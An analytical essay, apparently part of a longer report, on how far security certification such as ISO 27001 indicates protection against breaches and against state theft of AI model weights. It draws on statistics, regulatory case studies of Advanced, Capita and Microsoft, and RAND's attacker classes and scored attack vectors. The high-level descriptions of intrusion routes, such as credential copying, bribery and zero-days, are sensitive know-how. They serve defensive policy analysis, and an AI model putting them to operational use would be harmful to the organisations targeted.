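Researchers cannot directly observe threat, exposure or security, so they rely on indicators, which are observable things that tend to vary with these factors. A firm's industry indicates threat, its number of sites indicates exposure, and how quickly it installs updates indicates security. A certificate is meant to indicate security, but it can also indicate threat, because firms have more reason to get one if they or their customers expect attacks. If a study leaves out threat, it counts the effect of attackers' interest as an effect of the certificate.

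Woods and Böhme show that simple correlations of this kind can make security spending, or even installing updates, look as if it increased the rate of compromise. For example, Woods and Seymour note in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* that financial firms, such as banks and insurers, often fall victim despite investing in the best controls, because attackers target them more. When studies account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences between firms, especially if the studies combine several indicators of security.

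Von Skarczinski and his co-authors had survey data on 493 German firms, a quarter of which held some kind of IT security certification. They had no direct measure of threat, so they assumed that characteristics such as firm size could stand in for it. They combined certification with three other measures (regular risk assessments or penetration tests, simulated failures, and an advanced firewall) into one score for advanced security. Firms with higher scores had less disruption from their worst incident of the year, but certification contributed little to the score. Its weight was 0.099, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.534 for simulated failures. All the firms in the sample had suffered a costly incident, so the study cannot show whether certification prevents such incidents.

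### An example with 1,000 firms

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose attackers heavily target 100 of 1,000 firms, and that 80 of those 100 are certified, compared with 90 of the other 900. Certification lowers the yearly risk of an incident by a quarter in both groups, from 40 to 30 per cent among the heavily targeted firms and from 4 to 3 per cent among the rest.

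| Group | Certified firms | Expected incidents | Rate | Uncertified firms | Expected incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily targeted | 80 | 24 | 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Others | 90 | 2.7 | 3% | 810 | 32.4 | 4% |
| All firms | 170 | 26.7 | 15.7% | 830 | 40.4 | 4.9% |

Overall, certified firms have more than three times the incident rate of uncertified ones, although certification helps every firm that has it. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because 47 per cent of certified firms are heavily targeted, compared with 2 per cent of uncertified ones.

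A researcher who knew which firms were heavily targeted could easily correct for this. The expected number of incidents a year would be 57 if all 1,000 firms were certified (30 per cent of 100 plus 3 per cent of 900) and 76 if none were. The true effect of certification is therefore to reduce incidents by a quarter.

In practice the researcher has only an indicator of threat, such as industry. Suppose it correctly flags 80 per cent of the heavily targeted firms, whether or not they are certified, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. That would be a good indicator by the standards of this field. Among flagged firms, the rate is still 26.7 per cent for certified firms and 9.9 per cent for uncertified ones. Among unflagged firms, the rates are 7.5 and 4.2 per cent. Correcting for the indicator reduces the error, but certification still looks harmful in both groups. A study that "controls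 for industry" may therefore have corrected for only part of the difference in threat.

### Certification after a breach

The timing problem in the hospital and Israeli data can affect studies of certificates too, because a firm may get certified in response to a breach.

Survey evidence suggests that firms react to incidents in this way, at least in the controls they adopt. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) is based on repeated interviews with the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview. Those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. The evidence is weaker for certificates. The UK government's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Study Wave 5 Main report* groups ISO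 27001 with the two versions of Cyber Essentials, and finds that the rates at which organisations gained and lost these standards did not differ significantly between those that had had an incident and those that had not. An effect could still exist but be too small for the survey to detect.

In the same report, answers changed considerably between two interviews, with a 39 per cent loss of adherence to Cyber Essentials and a 13 per cent gain. Some of the losses came from organisations switching to another standard. The question also asked which standards an organisation "adheres" to, and a firm can follow ISO 27001 without being certified. Researchers who rely on such answers will put some firms in the wrong group, which usually makes any real difference between the groups look smaller.

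Certificate registers give exact dates, so a researcher can at least exclude incidents that came before certification. But a past breach may also be a sign that attackers are interested in the firm and may return. Firms also usually introduce new controls in the months before the audit, because the auditor wants to see them working. The risk may therefore have fallen before the certificate's date, and comparing the years before and after that date would miss part of the benefit.

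Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the effect of certification. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) makes such a comparison for a different security framework. It acknowledges that other changes in the organisations may have coincided with the new controls, and that the gains may reflect the general benefit of any structured work on security. A firm preparing for ISO 27001 often hires a security manager and replaces old software at the same time, and it might have done both without seeking the certificate.

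### Incidents that firms miss or keep quiet

Firms can report only the incidents they have noticed. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* warns that the survey may therefore systematically underestimate the real level of incidents. In the survey, 43 per cent of businesses said they had experienced a breach or attack in the past 12 months.

Certified firms probably notice more of their incidents than other firms do, because ISO 27001 encourages them to keep logs, monitor their systems and record incidents. Suppose the true incident rates are 3 per cent for certified firms and 4 per cent for comparable uncertified ones. If both groups missed the same share of their incidents, the recorded rate for certified firms would still be three quarters of the rate for the others. But if certified firms detect 90 per cent of their incidents and the others detect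 60 per cent, the recorded rates are 2.7 and 2.4 per cent, and certification appears to do slight harm. With these true rates, the benefit disappears from the data once the certified firms' detection rate is a third higher than that of the others.

In the 2022 version of *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises*, Gandal and his co-authors consider their estimate of the benefit of security controls too low, because firms that invest little in security may not know that someone attacked them.

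Even when firms notice an incident, what they report depends on who answers the survey and how the question is worded. In the German data, IT employees rated their firm's security higher than other respondents did, and the technical consequences of its worst incident lower. Von Skarczinski and colleagues could not tell whether the IT staff were better informed or were making their own work look good. In Britain, 82 per cent of the medium and large businesses in the longitudinal survey reported some kind of incident, compared with 65 per cent of medium and 69 per cent of large businesses in the breaches survey. The government says the two surveys are not comparable because their questions differ. A study that took its certified firms from one survey and its uncertified firms from the other could find a large difference that came only from the wording.

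Firms also keep some incidents secret. Interviewees in the longitudinal study suspected their suppliers of doing so. This could bias a comparison of certified and uncertified firms in either direction. A certified firm is more likely to have a procedure for reporting incidents, but it may have more to lose by disclosing one if its customers chose it for its certificate.

Researchers must also decide whether to count breaches outside the certificate's scope. Counting them shows whether certified companies are safer overall, which matters to customers, but understates what certification does for the systems it covers. To exclude them fairly, researchers would have to exclude breaches in comparable departments at uncertified companies, and published breach reports often don't identify the affected system in enough detail to do that.

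### How many firms a study needs

Suppose a researcher solves all these problems and finds two groups of firms that differ only in certification, with true yearly incident rates of 4 and 3 per cent. The observed rates will still differ from the true ones by chance. A study's statistical power is its probability of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time.

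With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the yearly outcomes vary by chance. For rates of 4 and 3 per cent, these terms come to 0.0675 and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0001, so the study needs about 5,300 firm-years (one firm followed for one year) in each group.

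Mirtsch and colleagues' survey of certified German companies had 125 respondents. A one-year study comparing those companies with 125 similar uncertified ones would be expected to find about four incidents in the certified group and five in the uncertified group. Its statistical power would be below 10 per cent. Even if the certified companies had no incidents and the others had five, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A small study that finds no significant effect is therefore very weak evidence that certification has no effect.

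Measuring the effect on rarer incidents requires far larger samples. Woods and Seymour cite a claims frequency of 0.12 per cent across all organisations in a study by the insurer At-Bay. If that were the yearly rate for uncertified firms and certification again cut it by a quarter, a study would need about 183,000 firm-years in each group. That is nearly twice the number of valid ISO 27001 certificates in the world. For the heavily targeted firms in the example, with rates of 40 and 30 per cent, about 350 firm-years in each group would be enough. Studies of heavily targeted firms can therefore be much smaller, as long as researchers can identify such firms.

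A narrow scope also makes the effect harder to detect. If half of a firm's incidents start in systems outside the certificate, and certification prevents a quarter of those inside, the firm's overall rate falls from 4 to 3.5 per cent, rather than to 3 per cent. This halves the effect and raises the sample needed in each group from about 5,300 to about 22,700.

All these figures depend on the assumption that incidents are independent of one another. They often aren't, because an attack on one widely used piece of software can hit hundreds or thousands of firms at once. If most of the incidents in a sample come from three such attacks, they provide evidence about only three events, and adding more firms that use the same software provides little more.

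### No known thefts in 20 developer-years

Very few organisations hold valuable model weights, and thefts are rare and may be hidden. Suppose five developers have each held such weights for four years, and none knows of a theft by a break-in. (The leaks of models from Meta and Mistral came from people with legitimate access.) Those 20 developer-years without a known theft of this kind rule out a very high risk, but they do not show that the risk is zero.

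Let *p* be the chance that a given developer suffers a theft in a given year, and assume for now that every theft comes to light. The chance of a year without a theft is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 20 such years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14 per cent a year. A well-known shortcut, dividing three by the number of years observed, gives 15 per cent. At 14 per cent a year, a developer would have a slightly more than even chance of losing its weights within five years.

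The bound is looser if some thefts go undetected. If *d* is the share of thefts that are detected, the chance of a detected theft in a given year is *d* × *p*. The same calculation limits only this product to 13.9 per cent, so the upper bound on *p* itself is 13.9 per cent divided by *d*.

| Share of thefts detected | 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
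| A quarter | 56% |
| 14 per cent or less | No bound below 100% |

In the last row, 20 developer-years without a known theft would be unsurprising even if thieves stole from every developer every year. Nobody knows the value of *d* for theft by a state, and nobody can work it out from a list of known thefts. It is probably much lower than for ordinary crime. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, but a state that has copied a weight file gains nothing by saying so, and the developer may not notice because it still has its own copy.

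A longer record would lower the bound only slowly. Reaching 1 per cent a year would take 298 developer-years without a known theft if every theft came to light, and about twice as many if only half did. Five developers would need 60 years to reach 298. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but states are likely to want the weights more as models become more capable. Years without a known theft of weaker models may therefore be poor evidence of the risk in the following year.

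Such a record also cannot show whether certified developers are safer. If certified developers account for 12 of the 20 years and uncertified ones for 8, the upper bounds are 22 and 31 per cent respectively. The bound for certified developers is lower only because there are more years of data on them.

### Why results for ordinary crime don't carry over to states

Data on ordinary incidents cannot show whether certification also prevents thefts by states, which may be too rare to study directly. The total number of incidents would be almost the same either way. Suppose uncertified firms suffer 4 ordinary incidents and 0.1 thefts by states per 100 firm-years. If certification prevents a quarter of the ordinary incidents and none of the thefts, the total falls from 4.1 to 3.1. If it also prevents half of the thefts, the total falls to 3.05. No realistic study could distinguish 3.1 from 3.05,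 so the measured benefit could be large even if certification gave no protection against states.

States also choose their targets differently from many criminals, who attack whichever firm offers the best return for their effort. A firm can avoid those criminals by being somewhat harder to attack than other firms, and much of the benefit seen in insurance data may come from this. An intelligence service that wants a particular developer's weights can't get them by attacking an easier firm.

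The measured benefit of the same control also depends on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose a firm has five independent ways in, each of which gives an attacker a 30 per cent chance of success, and a control closes one of them completely. For a criminal who picks one way at random and then moves on, the chance of success falls from 30 to 24 per cent, a reduction of a fifth. For an attacker who tries every way in, it falls from 83 to 76 per cent, a reduction of less than a tenth. This is consistent with the Google result on multi-factor authentication, in which the protection was weaker against targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour conclude that researchers should always measure effectiveness relative to a specific threat.

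Most studies also measure a different kind of harm from the theft of model weights. About a third of the German firms in the study by von Skarczinski and colleagues named a ransomware attack as their worst incident, and the researchers measured harm by downtime and direct costs. Good backups and a practised recovery plan reduce both. But a thief can copy weights without interrupting anything, and no backup can undo that. A firm could therefore report little harm in such a study and still be poorly prepared for the theft of its weights.

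A state can exploit an outdated server as easily as a criminal can, so a developer that leaves such servers open to the internet is vulnerable to both. Data on ordinary incidents can therefore show that a developer's security is weak, but they are much less useful for showing that it is strong enough.

### Studies that would help

Better studies of ordinary incidents are possible, and most of the necessary records already exist in separate places. Insurers know which clients made a claim and when, and many collect details of clients' security before selling a policy. Certification bodies hold the names of certified firms and the dates and scopes of their certificates, and ISO now takes its yearly count of certificates from a central database. If researchers could link insurance and certification records by company, they could follow thousands of firms from the date of certification and compare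 each with an uncertified firm of similar revenue and industry. Matching on revenue would be especially important, because the broker Gallagher Re found it to be the best predictor of claims. Linked records would provide a large sample and show whether a claim came before or after certification, but they would not show how much of a threat each firm faced. They would also miss uninsured firms and incidents that the insurer helped to resolve without a formal claim.

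A staggered mandate would control for differences in threat much better. A government that wants its suppliers certified could introduce the requirement in stages and draw lots to decide who goes first. The early and late groups would then be alike on average in threat, exposure and everything else, including factors nobody has thought to measure. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* recommends either this design or a comparison with carefully matched organisations.

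Suppliers could be required to get certified at different times. If 6,000 suppliers were split into three equal groups, with deadlines at the start of the second, third and fourth years, researchers could compare 2,000 certified suppliers with 4,000 still waiting in the second year, and 4,000 with 2,000 in the third. If the true rates are again 4 and 3 per cent, those two years would give the study about 80 per cent power. The result would describe firms that got certified because they had to, and the effect may well be larger for firms that wanted to. Differences in detection would also remain, so it would help if researchers monitored both groups from outside in the same way.

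The British longitudinal survey follows the same organisations over time, but it is too small to measure the effect of certification. It covered 794 organisations in 2025. Even if half of them were certified, it would take more than 13 waves of that size to reach the 5,300 organisation-years needed in each group.

Mandatory reporting would reduce the number of incidents that firms keep quiet. Laws that require firms to disclose data breaches created the lists on which many academic studies depend. Woods and Seymour think the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could also help researchers, provided the government publishes the reports in a usable form. They cite a public database of ransomware victims that a researcher compiled from press reports and several other studies later used. For research on certification, firms would need to report whether they held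 a certificate on the day of the incident and whether the affected system was within its scope. Uncertified firms would also have to report, using the same definition of an incident.

A reporting law can't make a firm disclose a theft it has not noticed. A law written around personal data may also miss weight theft altogether, because a thief can copy a weight file without touching customer records. To learn of such thefts, lawmakers would have to name model weights explicitly and require developers to report suspected as well as proven copying, since a developer may never be able to prove that a state took a copy.

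## How can a certified organisation still be breached?

Incident statistics reveal little about how attackers get into certified organisations. Official investigations of single breaches are more informative, because investigators can demand records that companies would never publish. But even a long official report may mention a certificate without giving its scope or date, which makes it hard to find out what the certificate covered.

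### A breach outside the certificate's scope

In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, fined the software company Advanced just over £3 million. Advanced supplies the National Health Service, among others. In August 2022 attackers broke into the network of its health and care division, copied about 19 gigabytes of data and then deployed ransomware. The stolen data included medical records and details of how to get into the homes of 890 people.

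The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reports Advanced's statement that its corporate network held Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter of the two Cyber Essentials certificates, before the attack. The health and care network did not have this certificate. The notice does not say when the certificate was issued.

Advanced regularly scanned its corporate network for known weaknesses. It had bought scanning tools for the health and care network too, but ran only two limited scans of web applications on it. The attackers logged in with a valid username and password, and about five and a half hours later they probably exploited a Windows flaw known as Zerologon to gain administrator privileges. Microsoft had released a fix for Zerologon two years earlier, and the flaw had the highest possible severity score. Cyber Essentials required companies to install such fixes within 14 days. Advanced could not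 tell the ICO whether it had installed this one on the affected server, because it had no accurate record of its updates.

The ICO found no evidence that the attackers had reached systems outside the health and care division. That could count in the certificate's favour, although the attackers may not have tried to reach other systems, and Advanced soon took some of those offline as a precaution. The certificate was irrelevant to a hospital that used the health and care software, because it covered a network that did not hold the hospital's records.

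Scopes can be narrower still. BSI certified BCS, the British professional body for computing, for its operations team's work, such as processing certifications and issuing results to candidates. This scope is legitimate, but a member who reads only that BCS is "ISO 27001 certified" might assume the certificate covers membership records. An AI developer could likewise have the servers behind a product certified but leave out the research cluster that stores its model checkpoints.

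### A known risk left in place

Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, runs pension schemes and other services for companies and public bodies. In March 2023 attackers stole its data on more than 6.6 million people. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined two companies in the group a total of £14 million in October 2025.

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to Capita calls the company an ISO 27001 "accredited organisation", which presumably means certified. The notice does not name the certifier or give the certificate's scope or date. Large groups often certify their subsidiaries separately, so the breached systems may or may not have been within a certificate's scope. Capita was almost certainly familiar with the standard, since it has offered ISO 27001 consultancy through the British government's online marketplace.

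The attack depended on a well-known weakness in how companies run Windows networks. A domain administrator account can control every machine in its part of the network. When someone logs in with such an account, the machine keeps a scrambled copy of the password in memory. An intruder who already controls that machine can take the copy and use it to act as the administrator. Companies usually defend against this by dividing administrator accounts into tiers, so that the most powerful ones can log in only to the most sensitive servers and never leave a copy on an ordinary machine.

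Capita had no such tiers. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report what they find, had warned it about this in August 2022. In January 2023 testers found the same problem in another part of the company and rated it a high risk. In February a repeat of the August test found the original problem still there and rated it a medium risk. Capita fixed the January finding on 22 March 2023, the day the attackers got in elsewhere, but the August finding was still open. About four and a half hours after their malicious file reached an employee's computer, the attackers were using a domain administrator account. Capita could not establish exactly how they obtained it, but the ICO thought they had most likely copied a password from a computer's memory.

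The ICO wrote that the failure to fix the problem "suggests that Capita plc had decided to accept the risk". This is the ICO's inference, and the notice cites no record of such a decision. Capita said it had been developing a tool to manage its most powerful accounts. It also said that its business units handled their own tests and that the company was too decentralised for anyone to analyse the reports together. The ICO replied that Capita's own rules required every unit to send its test reports to a central security office.

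ISO 27001 allows an organisation to accept a risk, so an auditor who found a properly approved decision to operate without tiers might have had no grounds for objecting. But if the reports reached the central office and nobody acted on them, the management system had failed, and an auditor ought to have noticed. Either way, customers could not have learned about the risk from the certificate. An AI developer might similarly accept that dozens of researchers can copy the weights, because tighter access would slow their work.

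### Controls that failed in operation

The malicious file arrived at 07:52, and by 08:00 Capita's security software had raised an alert with the second-highest priority. The alert was in plain English and identified the computer. Capita's security team had instructions for dealing with such alerts and aimed to respond to 95 per cent of them within an hour. The team isolated the computer 58 hours later, long after the attackers had moved on to other machines.

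Capita disputed part of this account. It said its software had automatically stopped the suspicious process at once. According to Capita, the team could not disconnect the laptop immediately, so it raised a ticket. The ICO noted that Capita's earlier answers had not mentioned an automatic stop. In any case, the process had run long enough to install the tools the attackers needed.

Capita had met its one-hour response target for fewer than 30 per cent of these alerts in every month since November 2022. The number of such alerts doubled in the three weeks before the attack, but the team had been missing the target well before that. The target was ordinary, as sixteen other security services that the ICO looked up promised to respond in a little over an hour on average.

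This failure would have been easy to find. Even in the best of those months, Capita met the target for only about 29 per cent of the alerts. If an auditor had picked five of that month's alerts at random, the chance that all five had been answered in time would have been about 1 in 500. Capita's senior managers already knew about the poor performance. The ICO lists ISO 27001, the standard Capita was certified against, among those the company was not following, and refers specifically to its guidance on fixing technical weaknesses and responding to alerts. The ICO made no judgement on the rest of the standard.

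The attackers then took about 975 gigabytes, nearly the size of a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each. Copying that much in a day takes about 90 megabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can carry. Almost all of the data left from 30 March onwards. Capita lost this data even though it had declared a major incident on the morning of 29 March, eight hours before the first data left.

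At Advanced, by contrast, a control worked but did not cover every system. The company used multi-factor authentication for two health and care applications that together held about 95 per cent of the division's personal data. The attackers entered through a system that required only a password and, according to the ICO, gained access to the whole health and care environment from there. Advanced had developed and tested multi-factor authentication for the remaining products more than a year earlier. It had not introduced it everywhere because it planned to replace those products and thought customers would object, although it could not produce evidence of their objections. In such a case, a Statement of Applicability could truthfully list multi-factor authentication as implemented, and an auditor who tested it only on the two largest applications would find nothing wrong.

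### What a sample can miss

Capita carried out 139 penetration tests between March 2022 and March 2023, but none covered the systems from which the attackers stole data. Capita said those systems had not met its criteria for a test, but the ICO objected that the criteria ignored how sensitive the data was. Eight of the nine affected business units held particularly sensitive information, such as health data or trade union membership. The ICO also found no evidence that Capita had ever carried out an internal security audit of the affected units. ISO 27001 requires internal audits at planned intervals, so it would be surprising if units within a certificate's scope had never had one.

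An auditor from a certification body has far less time than a company's own testers and has to rely on samples. Suppose a company has granted access to its systems 2,000 times and 20 of those grants, or 1 per cent, are improper, perhaps because the person has left or has more access than the job requires. An auditor who checks 25 grants at random has about a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (1,980/2,000 × 1,979/1,999 and so on, for 25 fractions).

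| Improper grants among 2,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none |
|---|---|
| 200 (10 per cent) | 7% |
| 100 (5 per cent) | 28% |
| 20 (1 per cent) | 78% |
| 1 | 99% |

An audit of a management system is mainly meant to detect widespread carelessness, and samples of this size do that well, but they are poor at detecting rare exceptions. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20 improper grants, the auditor would need to check about 280 grants. If the 20 improper grants remained in place and the auditor drew a new sample of 25 in each of three yearly audits, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of finding none of them in any of the three years.

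The bottom row is the most relevant to theft. The number of improper access grants matters to a customer worried about sloppy administration, but a thief needs only one that leads to the right files. Capita's attackers did most of their damage after taking over a single powerful account.

A sensible auditor would focus on the grants that carry the most risk. If 60 of the 2,000 grants gave administrator rights and the auditor drew all 25 from those, each of the 60 would have a 42 per cent chance of being selected, instead of just over 1 per cent. For model weights, the auditor could check every account that can read the files, if there are only a few. But the auditor has to know which accounts matter, which depends on the developer having identified the weights as something to protect.

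### The theft of Microsoft cloud email

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated a breach by a group that it linked to the Chinese government, and published its findings in 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. In May and June 2023 the group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

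The group did not need passwords because it could forge tokens. A token is a small piece of data that proves who someone is. A cloud service issues one when a person signs in and signs it with a secret key, so anyone who holds the key can make forgeries. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. That key should not have opened the mailboxes of governments and companies, but it did because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens.

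The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic warning for keys that were too old. The weakness resulted from an operational decision and lasted about two years. Microsoft's ISO 27001 certification covered Exchange Online, the email service, which also had FedRAMP authorisation for use by US agencies. Both involve at least yearly assessments, so several could have taken place while the old key remained valid. It is less clear whether any assessor should have found the problem, because a list of certified services does not show whether the scope included the older consumer system that used the key. An assessor who sampled keys from other systems would have had no reason to notice it.

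The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had and had written its own rule to detect unusual mailbox access. Microsoft then withdrew the key, but by the time of the board's report the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained it. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

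The theft came to light because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's servers, where a customer could see the traces. A theft of model weights could be harder to detect, because someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers leaves no such traces with the developer.

### Lax checks and unreliable evidence

All these failures could happen with a conscientious auditor. A careless one makes them more likely, and auditors have some reason to be lenient. The organisation under audit chooses the certifier, pays it and can switch to another. A certifier that often refuses certificates may lose clients to a more lenient rival, while the customers who rely on the certificate have no say in the choice. Accreditation is meant to counteract this, as is the rule that people who took no part in the audit make the final decision, although those people also work for the certifier.

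The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case of this kind in 2014 against TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked each site every year. According to the commission, it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, so no court tested the allegations. Like ISO certifiers, TRUSTe was paid by the companies it checked, though its seals were not ISO certificates and were not backed by the same accreditation system.

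It is hard to measure how lenient certifiers are, because outsiders seldom know what an auditor should have found. Companies that take card payments online may need an approved scanning firm to check their website for weaknesses. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an imitation online shop in which they could switch 35 known weaknesses on and off, then had six scanning services check it. None of the six fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and the shop could be certified while it still had serious weaknesses.

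They also examined 1,203 real shopping sites with a simpler tool of their own and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. This is weaker evidence about certifiers, since the figure does not show how many of those sites had passed a scan. Card scans are largely automatic, whereas an ISO 27001 auditor interviews people and reads documents, so the study's results cannot be applied directly to ISO 27001. They do show that accreditation alone does not guarantee thorough checks. Researchers could test management audits in a similar way by planting faults at a willing company, though it would cost much more.

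Even a strict auditor depends on evidence that the client supplies. The Capita investigation shows that such evidence can be unreliable even when nobody suggests it was forged. In January 2024 Capita told the ICO that the breach had affected about 2.9 million people whose data it handled for clients. Eight months later it corrected the figure to just over 6 million, because the first count had left out an analysis of its pension services. When the ICO asked for the latest internal security assessments of the breached units, Capita provided none and said it was replacing its assessment method. The ICO has legal powers to demand information and spent more than two years on the case. A certification auditor has no such powers and only a few days or weeks, but can withhold the certificate.

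### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that nobody promised it would prevent every breach. ISO 27001 requires an organisation to manage its risks, which includes deciding which ones are too expensive to remove. The ICO acknowledged that Capita's missing tiers would have been complex and costly to introduce across its many networks. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that companies have to balance security against their budgets, and that a regulator's finding made with hindsight is difficult to challenge. Every large company has many known weaknesses, and it is much easier to see which one mattered after a breach.

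They can also object to the choice of cases, which, like PECB's list, leaves out every organisation that avoided a breach. The cases can therefore show how protection fails but not how often. If certification halved the rate of serious breaches to 1 per cent a year, the holders of the nearly 97,000 valid ISO 27001 certificates would still suffer about 970 serious breaches a year.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of certification, but less so as a defence of relying on the certificate. If Capita's breach shows that it applied a good standard poorly, customers needed to know that, and they could not have learned it from the certificate. The ICO did not give much weight to certificates either. By law it can consider approved certification schemes when it sets a fine, and in both cases it found nothing relevant under that heading.

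The argument about managed risk is also stronger for some losses than for others. Capita says that since the breach it has strengthened its Windows network, tightened its management of powerful accounts and arranged regular penetration tests by outside firms. A company that makes such changes may be much safer afterwards, and most of its customers will suffer no lasting harm. An AI developer could make the same improvements after its weights were stolen, but they would protect only its next model.

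## How would a state steal model weights, and what level of security would stop it?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) starts with specific attackers, unlike ISO 27001. It defines five kinds, estimates how likely each is to succeed with various methods, and describes a security level that should stop each one. Two publications from 2026 have turned the third level, and part of the fifth, into lists of specific controls.

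### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts operations into five classes, called operational capacities (OC), by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the theft of research ideas, uses the same definitions.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
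| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access with far fewer resources |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
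| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. The top two, OC4 and OC5, describe states. According to RAND, the leading nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 effort for a handful. Whether a developer needs protection against OC5 therefore depends on whether a state would rank the developer's weights among its few most important targets.

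The budgets cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already has. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that has already paid for such a flaw can use it against several targets at little extra cost. Estimating the cost of breaking into a developer from scratch can therefore make the developer look safer than it is.

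### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and groups them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking, in which an attacker can run unauthorised code, take over an employee's credentials, break the system that controls access, or bypass it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software. The others are supply chain attacks, physical entry, human intelligence (such as bribery and blackmail), and access to networks and signals that are normally out of reach.

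For each vector, RAND gives each class of attacker a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are eight of the 38:

| Attack vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
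| Compromising services or equipment from a supplier | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 38 vectors, none score 4 or 5 for OC1, 2 do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. A top-priority state operation (OC5) would therefore probably succeed with about three quarters of them, so blocking a few would do little to stop it.

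States and criminals differ most in the methods that require patience or physical presence. A criminal group has little use for an employee who needs two years to reach a trusted position, but an intelligence service may well wait. Nine vectors get the lowest score for OC3 but a higher one for OC5, so a developer that prepared only for criminals might leave all nine open. RAND's text gives the number as eight, probably because it omits military takeover, which scores above the lowest level only for OC5.

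States also have far better access than criminal groups to zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Criminal groups score 4 for finding and using individual zero-days but only 2 for access to them at scale, compared with 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. An attacker with a large stock of zero-days can switch to another when a security update fixes one. Even widely examined software regularly turns out to have serious flaws. RAND found that researchers had reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a program that secures much of the internet's traffic.

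But a state doesn't always need rare tools. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. OC5 attackers score 5 for known flaws as well as unknown ones, and they have good reason to try the known ones first, since using an unknown one risks revealing it.

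### How reliable the scores are

A score of 5 means that an attack has a better than 80 per cent chance of success, but RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. A theft that required three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. If three independent operations each have a 30 per cent chance of success, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

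The scores also assume the victim is an average technology company with basic, widely available protection. If the vector defeats a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assume the victim has that defence. Attacks on a developer with much stronger security should be less likely to succeed, but the scores don't show how much less likely.

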